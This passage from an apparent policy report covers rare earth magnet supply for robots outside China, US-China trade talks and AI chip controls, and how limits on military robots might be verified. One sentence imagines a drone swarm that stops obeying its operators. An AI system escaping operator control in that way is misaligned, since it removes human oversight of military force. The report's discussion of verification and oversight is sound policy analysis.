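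China's refund of value-added tax on exported magnets matters less than the attention it gets would suggest. A kilogram of magnet takes about a third of a kilogram of NdPr oxide, which costs $33 if the oxide sells for $100 a kilogram. Lynas estimates that foreign magnet makers pay 13–20% more for Chinese material, which would add $4–7 per kilogram of magnet. That is $30–46 million a year for a factory making 7,000 tonnes from Chinese material, enough to wipe out a thin profit, but less than $25 per humanoid. China also charges import duty and value-added tax on foreign oxides and metals, so foreign refineries can hardly sell to Chinese magnet makers, the largest group in the world.

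Restrictions on equipment and staff could do more damage, because money does not easily replace experience. China's 2023 ban on exporting magnet-making technology is in force, and its October 2025 rules on equipment and technicians are suspended only until 10 January 2027. New plants can therefore count on getting Chinese furnaces, and the people who adjust them, for only a few more weeks. MP's chief operating officer warned investors that a minor disruption in a separation circuit can have effects lasting several weeks. A plant without access to experienced staff will take longer to recover.

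### Which stage lags most

Heavy rare earths lag furthest behind. Lynas became the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide in May 2025. MP is running its first circuits for separating heavy rare earths. It expects to start commercial production of dysprosium and terbium before the end of 2026, and of samarium and gadolinium in the first half of 2028.

MP's own ore probably contains too little dysprosium for the magnets it plans to make. Its Mountain Pass mine produced most or all of the 51,000 tonnes of rare earths that the United States mined in 2025. If the mine's bastnaesite matches Sanderson's average of 0.03% dysprosium, a year's output contains about 15 tonnes of the metal. The heat-resistant magnet grades that robot joints seem to need contain 28–42 grams of dysprosium per kilogram. The 3,000 tonnes of magnets planned at Independence would therefore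 need 84–126 tonnes if all were of those grades, or half as much with grain boundary diffusion. MP's stockpile of several hundred tonnes of heavy concentrate will help at first, but after that it will need ore from other suppliers. It plans to use the dysprosium mainly in its own magnets, including those for car motors.

New ore could come from Brazil, where USA Rare Earth has agreed to buy the Serra Verde mine for $2.8 billion, or from Saudi Arabia, where the Pentagon plans to finance a 49% stake in a refinery with the state miner Maaden and MP. Malaysia also has large clay deposits. Only Serra Verde is already a mine, and it still needs a separation plant outside China that can take its output. The American company Ucore has $18.4 million from the Pentagon for separation capacity in Louisiana, far less than a full-scale plant would cost.

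Metal-making comes second. Sanderson calls Less Common Metals, at Ellesmere Port in England, the only rare earth metal producer outside Asia. MP is at least a partial exception, since it makes magnet precursor materials in Texas. USA Rare Earth bought Less Common Metals in late 2025, so one of the few independent metal suppliers now belongs to a company that will need metal for its own magnets. A magnet factory that can't get metal elsewhere has to buy it from China, as many now do.

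Precision gears may also be scarce, but the leading makers are Japanese and German, so Beijing does not control the supply. The Next Web cites a McKinsey estimate that the gearbox makes up 30–50% of an actuator's cost, and reports that buyers spend a long time testing a gear before they approve it. Nate Evans warns that new capacity takes years. His business sources parts for manufacturers and gains if customers worry about supply, but the warning fits what is known about strain-wave gears.

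### Actuators and battery cells

Evidence on new actuator plants consists mostly of contracts. Schaeffler's agreement with Humanoid covers at least a million joints by 2031. That is enough for about 33,000 robots with 30 joints each, or 6,000–7,000 robots a year. This yearly rate is several times the number of humanoids that all makers outside China built in 2025. At 50–100 grams of magnet per joint, the whole order would need only 50–100 tonnes, one or two weeks' output from Independence at full capacity. Schaeffler could therefore buy the magnets outside China without much trouble if it were willing to pay more and a supplier were willing to cut them.

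The orders depend on Humanoid selling that many robots. Schaeffler has invested in the company and will deploy a four-digit number of Humanoid's robots by 2032, starting in Herzogenaurach this month. Because Schaeffler is a supplier, shareholder and customer of Humanoid, the contract is weaker evidence of outside demand than its size suggests.

Battery cells are the easiest part to buy from outside China, at least as finished goods. Panasonic opened a plant in Kansas in July 2025 with a planned capacity of about 32 gigawatt-hours a year, over seventy times what a million robots like Unitree's G1 would need. But new cell makers fail too. The Swedish company Northvolt, which had raised more money than any other European battery start-up, went bankrupt in March 2025 after producing a small fraction of its planned output.

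Cell plants also depend on Chinese materials. Akimitsu gives graphite processing a concentration score of 8,649, which corresponds to one country with about 93% of the market. To keep more battery metal in the country, the United States introduced an export licence requirement in August 2026 for "black mass", the shredded remains of old lithium-ion batteries, and for tungsten scrap, which toolmakers need. The rule, which the law firm Thompson Hine (2026) describes as temporary, uses the same instrument as China's rare earth controls, but it helps only if American refiners can process the scrap. Otherwise recyclers lose their foreign customers and the metal stays in storage.

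### European plants and the 65% cap

The European Union's Critical Raw Materials Act sets a 2030 target that no single outside country should supply more than 65% of the Union's consumption of any strategic raw material, at any stage of processing. The target binds governments loosely, and no company pays a fine if Europe misses it.

The refining target is within reach. Solvay runs a separation plant at La Rochelle in France, and Sanderson cites a forecast that its expansion could meet 30% of Europe's demand for magnet rare earths by 2030. If China supplied all the rest, its share would still be 70%, so Europe needs at least one more source. Caremag's French refinery, which has Japanese funding, or oxide from Lynas could provide the additional supply. The Next Web is less hopeful, writing that Europe has almost no refining capacity to meet the target. The two views differ mainly on whether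 Solvay's expansion will happen on time.

Magnets are much further from 65%, because China makes 94% of the world's sintered magnets and Europe's own plants are small. From 2028, the same law will require labels, digital records and figures for recycled content on products with more than 0.2 kilograms of magnets, including industrial robots. Those rules will not create a new supplier, but they should make it easier to find out how many Chinese magnets Europe imports inside machines, which customs codes do not show.

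### American rules on magnets in weapons

From 1 January 2027, American defence contractors may not use rare earth materials or magnets from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In the spring of 2026, CSIS doubted that contractors could comply unless much more capacity opened first, and little has opened since. In July the US government proposed further limits on Chinese materials in defence supply chains, according to CNA's *US seeks to limit key materials from China* (2026).

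Beijing has banned dual-use exports to American military users since December 2024, and from January the Pentagon will refuse Chinese magnets in military robots and drones, even if they get past Beijing's ban. A contractor that obeys will have no Chinese supply left to lose, so Beijing will lose its leverage over that company, but the resulting shortage may last until 10X opens. Waivers seem likely in the meantime. The rule will also give defence companies a strong reason to outbid other buyers for magnets made in America, Germany and Japan, which will leave fewer for makers of civilian robots.

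### When supply without China could meet robot demand

Makers outside China built about 1,400 humanoids in 2025, which needed only about five tonnes of magnets at 3.5 kilograms each. Non-Chinese factories made roughly 12,000 tonnes. The table gives estimates, as of December 2026, of when robot makers outside China could build robots in large numbers and buy all their magnets without Chinese material or a Chinese licence. The estimates are judgements based on the plant schedules above, and each range has perhaps a three-in-four chance of including the right year.

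| Humanoids built outside China per year | Magnets needed | Ordinary magnets | Heat-resistant magnets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 350 t | 2028 (2027–2030) | 2030 (2028–2033) |
| 1 million | 3,500 t | 2031 (2029–2034) | 2033 (2030–2038) |

The first date assumes that Independence approaches 3,000 tonnes during 2028 and that robot makers can get an eighth of its output. The date for a million robots depends on 10X, which Deese and colleagues expect to reach full capacity in 2030, and on at least one other large plant, since carmakers and the Pentagon will take most of 10X's magnets. A million robots with heat-resistant magnets would need 98–147 tonnes of dysprosium a year. Even with grain boundary diffusion they would need 49–74 tonnes, at least three times what Mountain Pass ore probably contains. Because of this shortfall, the last estimate depends on a new clay mine and a separation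 plant both working on time, which makes it the latest and its range so wide.

Weak sales of electric cars would bring all four dates forward, because cars compete for the same magnets. A Chinese price cut lasting two or three years could push the later dates back towards 2040, because most of the companies behind MP have no price floor. The estimates cover only magnets, and American robot makers will still need somebody to wind their motors.

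## What the restrictions won in negotiations between Washington and Beijing

Large supplies of magnets from outside China are still years away, so Beijing has had time to bargain with its export licences. The two governments have held six main rounds of talks since May 2025. Robot parts were not a separate item on the agenda, but China's April 2025 rule treats a dysprosium magnet the same whether it goes into a robot's knee or a car. Robot makers therefore depend on terms that negotiators set with much larger industries in mind.

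American concessions on technology are the best test of what China's mineral restrictions won, because Washington guards that technology closely. It restricts exports of Nvidia's AI chips, including the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to meet earlier American limits, and the more powerful H200. For some weeks in 2025 it also blocked exports of chip-design software. On 29 September 2025 it issued a subsidiaries rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own at least half of.

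| Round | What China relaxed | What the US relaxed | Agreed on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | Tariffs, some other countermeasures | Tariffs | Nothing |
| London, June 2025 | Pace of mineral licensing | Chip-design software; H20 chips (link disputed) | Nothing |
| South Korea, October 2025 | October 2025 rules, for a year | Subsidiaries rule, for a year; some tariffs | Nothing |
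| Beijing, May 2026 | Promise to "address" shortages, in the White House's words | No technology controls | Plan for government talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | Truce extended by two months | Truce extended by two months | Channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing new on minerals | Nothing; new chip curbs three days earlier | "Minimum guardrails" |

### Geneva and London

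The Geneva talks ended with a joint statement on 12 May 2025. Washington cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and Beijing cut its own from 125% to 10%, both initially for 90 days. Beijing also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. American officials took this to include the rare earth rule of 4 April. But the rule applied to every country, so Beijing could argue that it was not aimed at the United States, and Beijing kept it in force.

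The cost of tariffs explains the Geneva agreement better than the magnet restrictions do. In early May most factories still had magnets in stock, but tariffs above 100% had nearly stopped trade between the two countries, and American retailers were warning of empty shelves.

The magnet shortage got worse after Geneva. China's magnet exports in May were about a quarter of their March level, and car plants began to stop production. Washington responded in late May by cutting China off from chip-design software and some aircraft engine parts, and Trump accused Beijing of breaking the Geneva deal. Negotiators met again in London on 9 and 10 June. Reuters' *Fall in China's exports of rare earth magnets stokes supply chain fears* (2025) describes the result as a deal to ease the flow of critical minerals. Later that month, China's commerce ministry said it would approve export applications that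 met its rules and Washington would cancel a series of restrictions. The software companies announced in early July that they could sell to China again.

China thus regained software that it had lost only because of the quarrel over minerals, and ended up where it had been in April.

It is less clear whether the restrictions won the licences for Nvidia's H20 chip. Washington had blocked its sale to China in April, and in mid-July Nvidia announced that licences would follow. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets". But in June the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who led the talks, had told senators that nobody was trading chips for rare earths. In July he called the H20 a negotiating chip that he had used in Geneva and London. By then both men were defending a decision that many in Congress disliked, which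 gave them a reason to present it as part of a bargain rather than a favour to Nvidia. Beijing's conduct also fits poorly with a bargain, because within weeks it was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

### The exchange in South Korea

Before Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025, Beijing had issued its October rules ten days after Washington's subsidiaries rule, and Trump had responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff from November.

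The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side promised. China would suspend the October rules for a year, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025. The United States would suspend the subsidiaries rule for a year from 10 November 2025 and cut its tariffs by ten percentage points. The list includes no concession on AI chips. *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (Lowenkron, 2025) presents the White House's account as a direct exchange, in which China pauses its magnet controls in return for relief on the subsidiaries rule. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* notes that the deal left out the larger concessions that had alarmed members of Congress and returned both countries to where they had been before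 September.

The suspension of the subsidiaries rule is the American concession most clearly linked to minerals. Hardly any of Beijing's October rules had taken effect, so Washington was reacting to a threat rather than a shortage. Beijing probably had the rules ready, since six coordinated announcements with long technical lists would be hard to write in ten days. But Beijing also gave up its threat two days before a 100% tariff was due, so Washington could reasonably feel that it had won too.

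The White House claimed to have won much more than the suspension. It announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls by issuing general licences for American users and their suppliers. But Beijing left the April rule in force, and shortages continued. Mining Weekly's *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) reports that some American aerospace companies paused production early in 2026 because they had run out of yttrium. It also cites an official who said that the White House had to intervene with Beijing on behalf of one large company, which was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it lacked a licence. This case supports the idea that Beijing gets more from controlling individual approvals than from a general embargo.

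Washington made its biggest concession on AI chips outside the six rounds of talks. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. China announced no new mineral relief in return.

### Two accounts of the Beijing summit

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Afterwards the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced agreements on trade and general relations. As quoted in The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026), it stated that China "will address US concerns" about shortages of minerals "including yttrium, scandium, neodymium, and indium". China would also address concerns about its restrictions on processing equipment and technology.

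The choice of minerals is odd from a robot maker's point of view. Neodymium does not need a licence under any rule in force, so either American buyers were facing delays that China had not announced or the drafters were careless. The list omits dysprosium and terbium, which the April rule does cover and which heavy-duty joints seem to need. The word "including" leaves room for them, but the named minerals reflect the problems of aerospace and chip companies.

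China's commerce ministry left rare earths out of its first summary, issued the day before the White House's. S&P Global (2026) noted that the American text did not mention the suspended October rules, which were due to return in November. In a later statement that did cover rare earths, Beijing promised that the two sides would study each other's "reasonable and lawful" concerns together, and that it would review applications for civilian use under its export control law.

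Gabriel Wildau, an analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, told Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) that the inconsistencies between the two accounts, including those on rare earths, were minor. That is fair for relations as a whole, but the difference on rare earths matters to anyone waiting for a magnet. The licensing office was already reviewing civilian applications under Chinese law. Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026) also notes that the American text did not call for an end to the controls, although the White House had announced seven months earlier that their end was settled.

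The accounts differed on aircraft too. China was to buy 200 Boeing jets, and according to Beijing, Washington would guarantee a supply of engines and parts in return. Aircraft parts gave Washington leverage of its own. NTD's *China’s Rare Earth Magnet Exports to US Dip as Global Shipments Grow* reports that in August 2025 Trump named them as a countermeasure to the rare earth restrictions, saying that 200 of China's Boeing jets could be grounded. Jet engines need yttrium, so a Chinese refusal to supply it could now delay engines that China itself wants.

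Nothing changed on chips. Trump said he had discussed Nvidia's chips with Xi (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026), but The Next Web (2026) concluded that rare earths and chips "did not move together in Beijing".

The two governments did not settle whether the truce would continue past November. Bessent said that the United States was "not in a rush to extend" it, while the Chinese ministry called an extension "in the common interest" (China Briefing, *The Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026). If China were confident that it could extract more by threatening shortages, it would have little reason to be the keener of the two. The truce came under strain in June, when China put ten American firms on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) describes this as a return to tit-for-tat moves.

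### Robots enter the dispute

By September the American ban on new foreign robots was part of the argument over minerals. The Standard's *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* cites a source briefed on meetings where Chinese officials answered American complaints about rare earths by saying that the FCC's restrictions violated the truce agreed in Busan. The restrictions also cover drones, consumer routers, power inverters and other goods. In August Beijing had sanctioned several American auditing firms, including the RBA, in what it called a response to the FCC's measures as a group.

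This is the most direct link between robots and mineral licences in the diplomatic record, but it comes from one unnamed source and does not show that Beijing held up any licence because of the robot ban. The FCC's restrictions have so far stayed in place despite the complaint.

Beijing also sent friendlier signals before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. After two months without any yttrium exports to the United States, China shipped 27 tonnes in July, its second-highest monthly figure since January 2025, and several American firms received licences after long waits. But magnet exports to the United States fell in August, so the summer's figures could suggest either pressure or goodwill, depending on the product.

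The two presidents extended the truce by two months. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the White House as saying that work on rare earths would continue "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels". Eleven months earlier, the White House had announced the end of China's controls, and now it was hoping for adequate shipments under them. Beijing may have gained more from that change than from any single concession, because the April rule now looks like a permanent condition of trade, and Washington negotiates within it.

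### The chip curbs before Shenzhen

On 9 November 2026, China formally extended the suspension of its October rules, and both governments put the longer truce into effect (Fitzgerald 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). The truce now expires on 10 January 2027. A week after the extension, and three days before Trump was to meet Xi again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls.

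*What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes the new rule, which requires companies to get a licence to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Data-centre operators also need a licence to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, which closes a route for Chinese companies to rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The rule did not affect the H200, which Bessent said after the summit was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

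Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction" but did not bring back its October rules. Xi met Trump as planned, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports warm words but no resolution of the disputes over chips. If China had suspended its mineral rules in exchange for American restraint on AI chips, it got little in return that week.

### Did minerals win the chip concessions?

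The table below lists the four times Washington relaxed a technology control during this period. The last column gives a judgement of how likely Washington would have been to keep each control for at least another six months if Beijing had offered nothing on minerals.

| American relaxation | Restriction dated from | Relaxed | Main rival explanation | Chance that minerals made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
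| Chip-design software | May 2025 | July 2025 | Software companies' lost sales | 85% |
| H20 chip | April 2025 | July 2025 | Nvidia's lobbying | 40% |
| Subsidiaries rule | September 2025 | November 2025 | Tariff costs, soybean exports | 85% |
| H200 chip | 2022 | December 2025 | Nvidia's lobbying, the government's 25% share | 15% |

The American restrictions whose reversal is strongly linked to minerals were only weeks old. China's controls succeeded in undoing new American measures, but there is little sign that they loosened old ones. Of the four decisions, only the one on the H200 left China with better access to American technology than it had at the start of 2025, and it has the weakest link to minerals.

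American importers were losing money on tariffs and farmers were losing money on soybeans, which is a serious alternative explanation for the tariff cuts. Those losses do less to explain why Washington suspended the subsidiaries rule. Exporters disliked the rule because they would have had to trace the ownership of every Chinese customer, but companies complain about most export controls and seldom get one suspended in six weeks.

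Lobbying explains the Nvidia decisions better. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) describes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as close to Trump and perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI hardware to China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that Huang was a late addition to Trump's delegation in May. Huang resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal, and the new chip curbs came out four days later. But the Commerce Department must have been preparing them while Huang was still chief executive, because a rule covering five countries and remote computing takes longer than four days to write.

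China has bought few of these chips, which also counts against the idea that it wanted them badly enough to trade minerals for them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributes to China's effort to build its own chips. Beijing may still value the option to buy, and Bessent has an interest in playing down what Washington gave away.

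China's position in minerals may also have deterred Washington from imposing restrictions that nobody outside government heard about, though this is harder to test because it would leave few traces. Any such deterrence was clearly incomplete, because during the truce Washington barred new foreign drones and robots from its market and tightened its chip rules. At most, China's position seems to have made American officials more careful about measures as sweeping as the subsidiaries rule.

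The October rules helped to get the subsidiaries rule suspended, and American pressure through tariffs, software and aircraft parts probably helped to get the October rules suspended in turn. Robot makers still face the April rule, the stricter October rules could return on 11 January, and nobody has promised these companies a supply of magnets.

### What the summits agreed on AI

The AI agreements of 2026 came out of the same meetings. After the May summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The brief notice does not mention minerals. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the planned talks the first between the two countries on AI under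 the Trump administration.

In September both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. According to Fortune's account of the Chinese statement, they will set up "a communication mechanism" for such incidents, discuss the risks and benefits of AI, and hold a dialogue on it in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Neither government defined an incident, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover, for example, a drone swarm that stops obeying its operators near a border. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

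The Shenzhen outcome is vaguer still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety, and that Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence without defining it. It does not list the guardrails or quote a joint text.

Bessent gave more detail the next day, saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He then said the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", a much narrower promise. An armed drone that picks a single target by itself would break a rule about "any" military decision but might not break one about major actions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed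 to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Neither government has published a statement that makes the incident channel or the guardrails conditional on mineral licences, and press accounts of the summits do not report such a condition. The White House covered rare earths and AI together in September, but as separate items. Bessent came closest to addressing the question in November, when he said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries, but he was talking about the AI race, not minerals.

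The two governments had also begun to talk about AI before China required licences for any rare earth exports. They met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. So neither side needed a mineral shortage to start talking. In July 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) urged both governments to keep export controls off the agenda of the new talks, and the outcomes published so far are consistent with that advice.

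The connection between the mineral rules and the AI talks is more likely to be indirect. The truce of October 2025 rested partly on China suspending those rules, and without the truce the presidents would probably not have met three times in 2026. Bessent, who runs the trade talks, was also due to take part in the AI dialogue at Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than four weeks before the truce expires. If it lapses and the AI talks continue, that will be much better evidence that the two tracks are separate than either government's statements.

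## Could robot parts be counted and inspected? A comparison with AI chips and nuclear material

Neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how it would check that the other is keeping to the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Suppose they went further and each bloc promised to own no more than 100,000 walking robots fit for military use, with 10,000 hidden robots counting as a serious breach. The calculations below use these numbers only as an illustration. A Unitree G1 weighs 35 kilograms, and hundreds would fit in one shipping container, so inspectors could not expect to find hidden robots by searching for them. They might do better to track a part that every robot needs.

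Counting parts can help only with limits on the number of robots. A drone that waits for an operator's order to fire may differ from one that picks its own targets only in its software, which its owner can replace in minutes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

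### Why AI chips suit verification

Most proposals for checking AI agreements focus on data-centre chips, because training a large model takes thousands of them and a great deal of electricity. These chips also come from very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, and that three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors at a small number of plants could therefore record nearly every new AI chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip supply chain with nuclear technology. Each item with civilian uses on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

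Rules on high-end data-centre chips would affect little else. These chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, which easily justifies a serial number, a registry entry and an occasional inspection.

An AI chip can also help prove where it is, because it holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5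 million a year for the servers. They also propose that an agency pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners 24–48 hours to ship those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate, which is too little time to bring a chip back from another country.

Congress is considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require some such check on exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, that the company could do it. Nvidia's industry association has called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the act would accept merely "periodic"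 inspections, which owners could prepare for if they could predict them.

### Problems the chip researchers concede

Location checks are easier to fool than the speed-of-light calculation implies. A smuggler can connect a distant chip by an unusually direct line, so that its replies arrive as quickly as those from a legitimate site on the ordinary internet. Avellar and Grunewald add that chips cannot reply while in transit or in a warehouse. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* still rates timed replies, backed by physical inspections, as the best option. It predicts that they will give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings.

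Inspectors can also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, dummies with copied labels and serial-number stickers stood in for the missing servers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Undeclared chips are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to an owner. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. But satellites reliably spot data centres only above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. As the computing power needed to break an agreement falls, searching for hidden sites becomes impractical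 sooner than the other checks.

Robots are well below that limit. If 10,000 G1s each recharged their 0.42-kilowatt-hour battery once a day, they would draw 175 kilowatts on average, less than 2% of what satellites need to detect them. Robots in storage would draw no power.

The chip technologies most useful for a treaty are the least developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that meters built into chips, proof of what a chip has trained, and hardware off-switches all still need research. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the meters and four more years to deploy them widely enough. The paper recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, because a state with a good laboratory could defeat any lock on a single chip but could hardly do so secretly on thousands.

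Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would make inspections easier by gathering most AI chips into monitored sites. Working robots could not be gathered this way because they have to be where their work is.

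### How nuclear inspectors keep accounts

Under nuclear safeguards, each state declares its own material and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declaration. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material, measure its radiation, and leave seals and cameras behind. They then compare the results with the plant's books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

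An IAEA policy document (2014) describes accounting for nuclear material as the core of safeguards. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, according to its annual statement.

The accounts have to be accurate enough to reveal the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these are the approximate amounts from which someone might make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses, not the smallest amounts that would work. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which its budget would not cover. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* adds that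 inspectors should be able to detect a loss in about the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon, assuming it had the other parts ready.

Accounting is easiest when the material comes in separate items. At an ordinary reactor, inspectors can count numbered fuel assemblies. At plants that handle powders, gases or solutions, they must measure amounts, and small errors add up. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2% of throughput at enrichment plants and about 1% at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. At a separation plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

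Inspectors can also miss a secret programme even when the accounts at declared sites are correct. Iraq hid one from the IAEA in the 1980s, and the agency has since looked at a country's nuclear activities as a whole.

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including the United States and China, have agreed to export reactors, fuel and similar goods to states without nuclear weapons only if those states accept IAEA inspections. Belfield proposes a similar bargain for advanced chips, in which countries could import them only if their AI regulation passed international checks.

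### A 1% leak in the magnet trade

Magnets resemble plutonium solution more than fuel assemblies, because inspectors would have to weigh them in bulk. China's exports in July 2025, which customs put at 5,577 tonnes, show how accurate the accounts would need to be. Suppose that 1% escaped the records, for example because exporters mislabelled it:

0.01 × 5,577 tonnes = 56 tonnes a month

The number of robots this could supply depends on how much magnet each one needs.

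| Magnet per robot | Robots from one month's leak | Robots from a year's leak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 27,900 | 335,000 |
| 3.5 kg | 15,900 | 191,000 |
| 4.5 kg | 12,400 | 149,000 |

On the middle estimate, one month's leak could supply magnets for about as many humanoids as the world built in 2025. This is an upper limit, because a magnet cut for a car may not fit a robot and the builder would still need the other parts. But China exports only about a third of its magnets, so a 1% leak across its whole output would be about three times as large.

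To build 10,000 hidden robots, a state would need 35 tonnes of magnets, or 0.05% of a year's Chinese exports at the July rate. To detect a loss that small, magnet accounts would have to be about four times as accurate as those the IAEA expects from an enrichment plant. Such accuracy would be hard to achieve in a magnet factory because cutting and grinding turn much of the raw material into waste. A dishonest factory could also record good magnets as scrap.

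Magnets do badly on almost every other test too. Factories cannot give them a permanent serial number, because a recycler can crush old magnets and press the powder into new ones. They last for decades, and the magnets in two or three scrapped electric car motors contain enough material for a humanoid. They contain no electronics, so they cannot respond to a signal or be switched off. A state could also avoid magnet controls by using ferrite motors and accepting a heavier robot.

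### Actuators, batteries and onboard chips

The table below applies the same tests to the other parts. Its entries are judgements. Those on serial numbers and remote disabling describe what designers could build, which is often more than they have built.

| Test | Data-centre AI chips | Magnets | Actuators | Battery packs | Onboard chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Very few plants | Many firms, mostly Chinese | Many firms in several countries | Many firms in several countries | Few designers, many suitable chips |
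| Other uses | Few outside AI | Cars, wind turbines, electronics | Factory arms and other machines | Power tools, electric bicycles | Cars, cameras, tablets |
| Lasting identity | Yes, with a secret key | No | Possible in the electronics | Possible in the electronics | Yes, in many models |
| Useful life | Several years | Decades | Years, less under heavy load | About 1,000 charges | Many years |
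| After use | Resale | Regrinding into new magnets | Repair with new gears or windings | Shredding | Resale or salvage |
| Remote disabling | Possible | Impossible | Possible until someone swaps the electronics | Possible until someone rewires the cells | Possible |

Actuators are easier to track than magnets, mainly because robots use a much larger share of them. China built more than 700,000 industrial robots in 2025, which needed at least 4.2 million actuators at six joints each. Its 12,800 humanoids, at 30 joints each, needed another 380,000. Humanoids accounted for about 8% of these actuators but less than 0.05% of the world's magnets. The 300,000 actuators in 10,000 hidden robots would equal about 6% of the total, and even rough accounts should reveal a gap that large.

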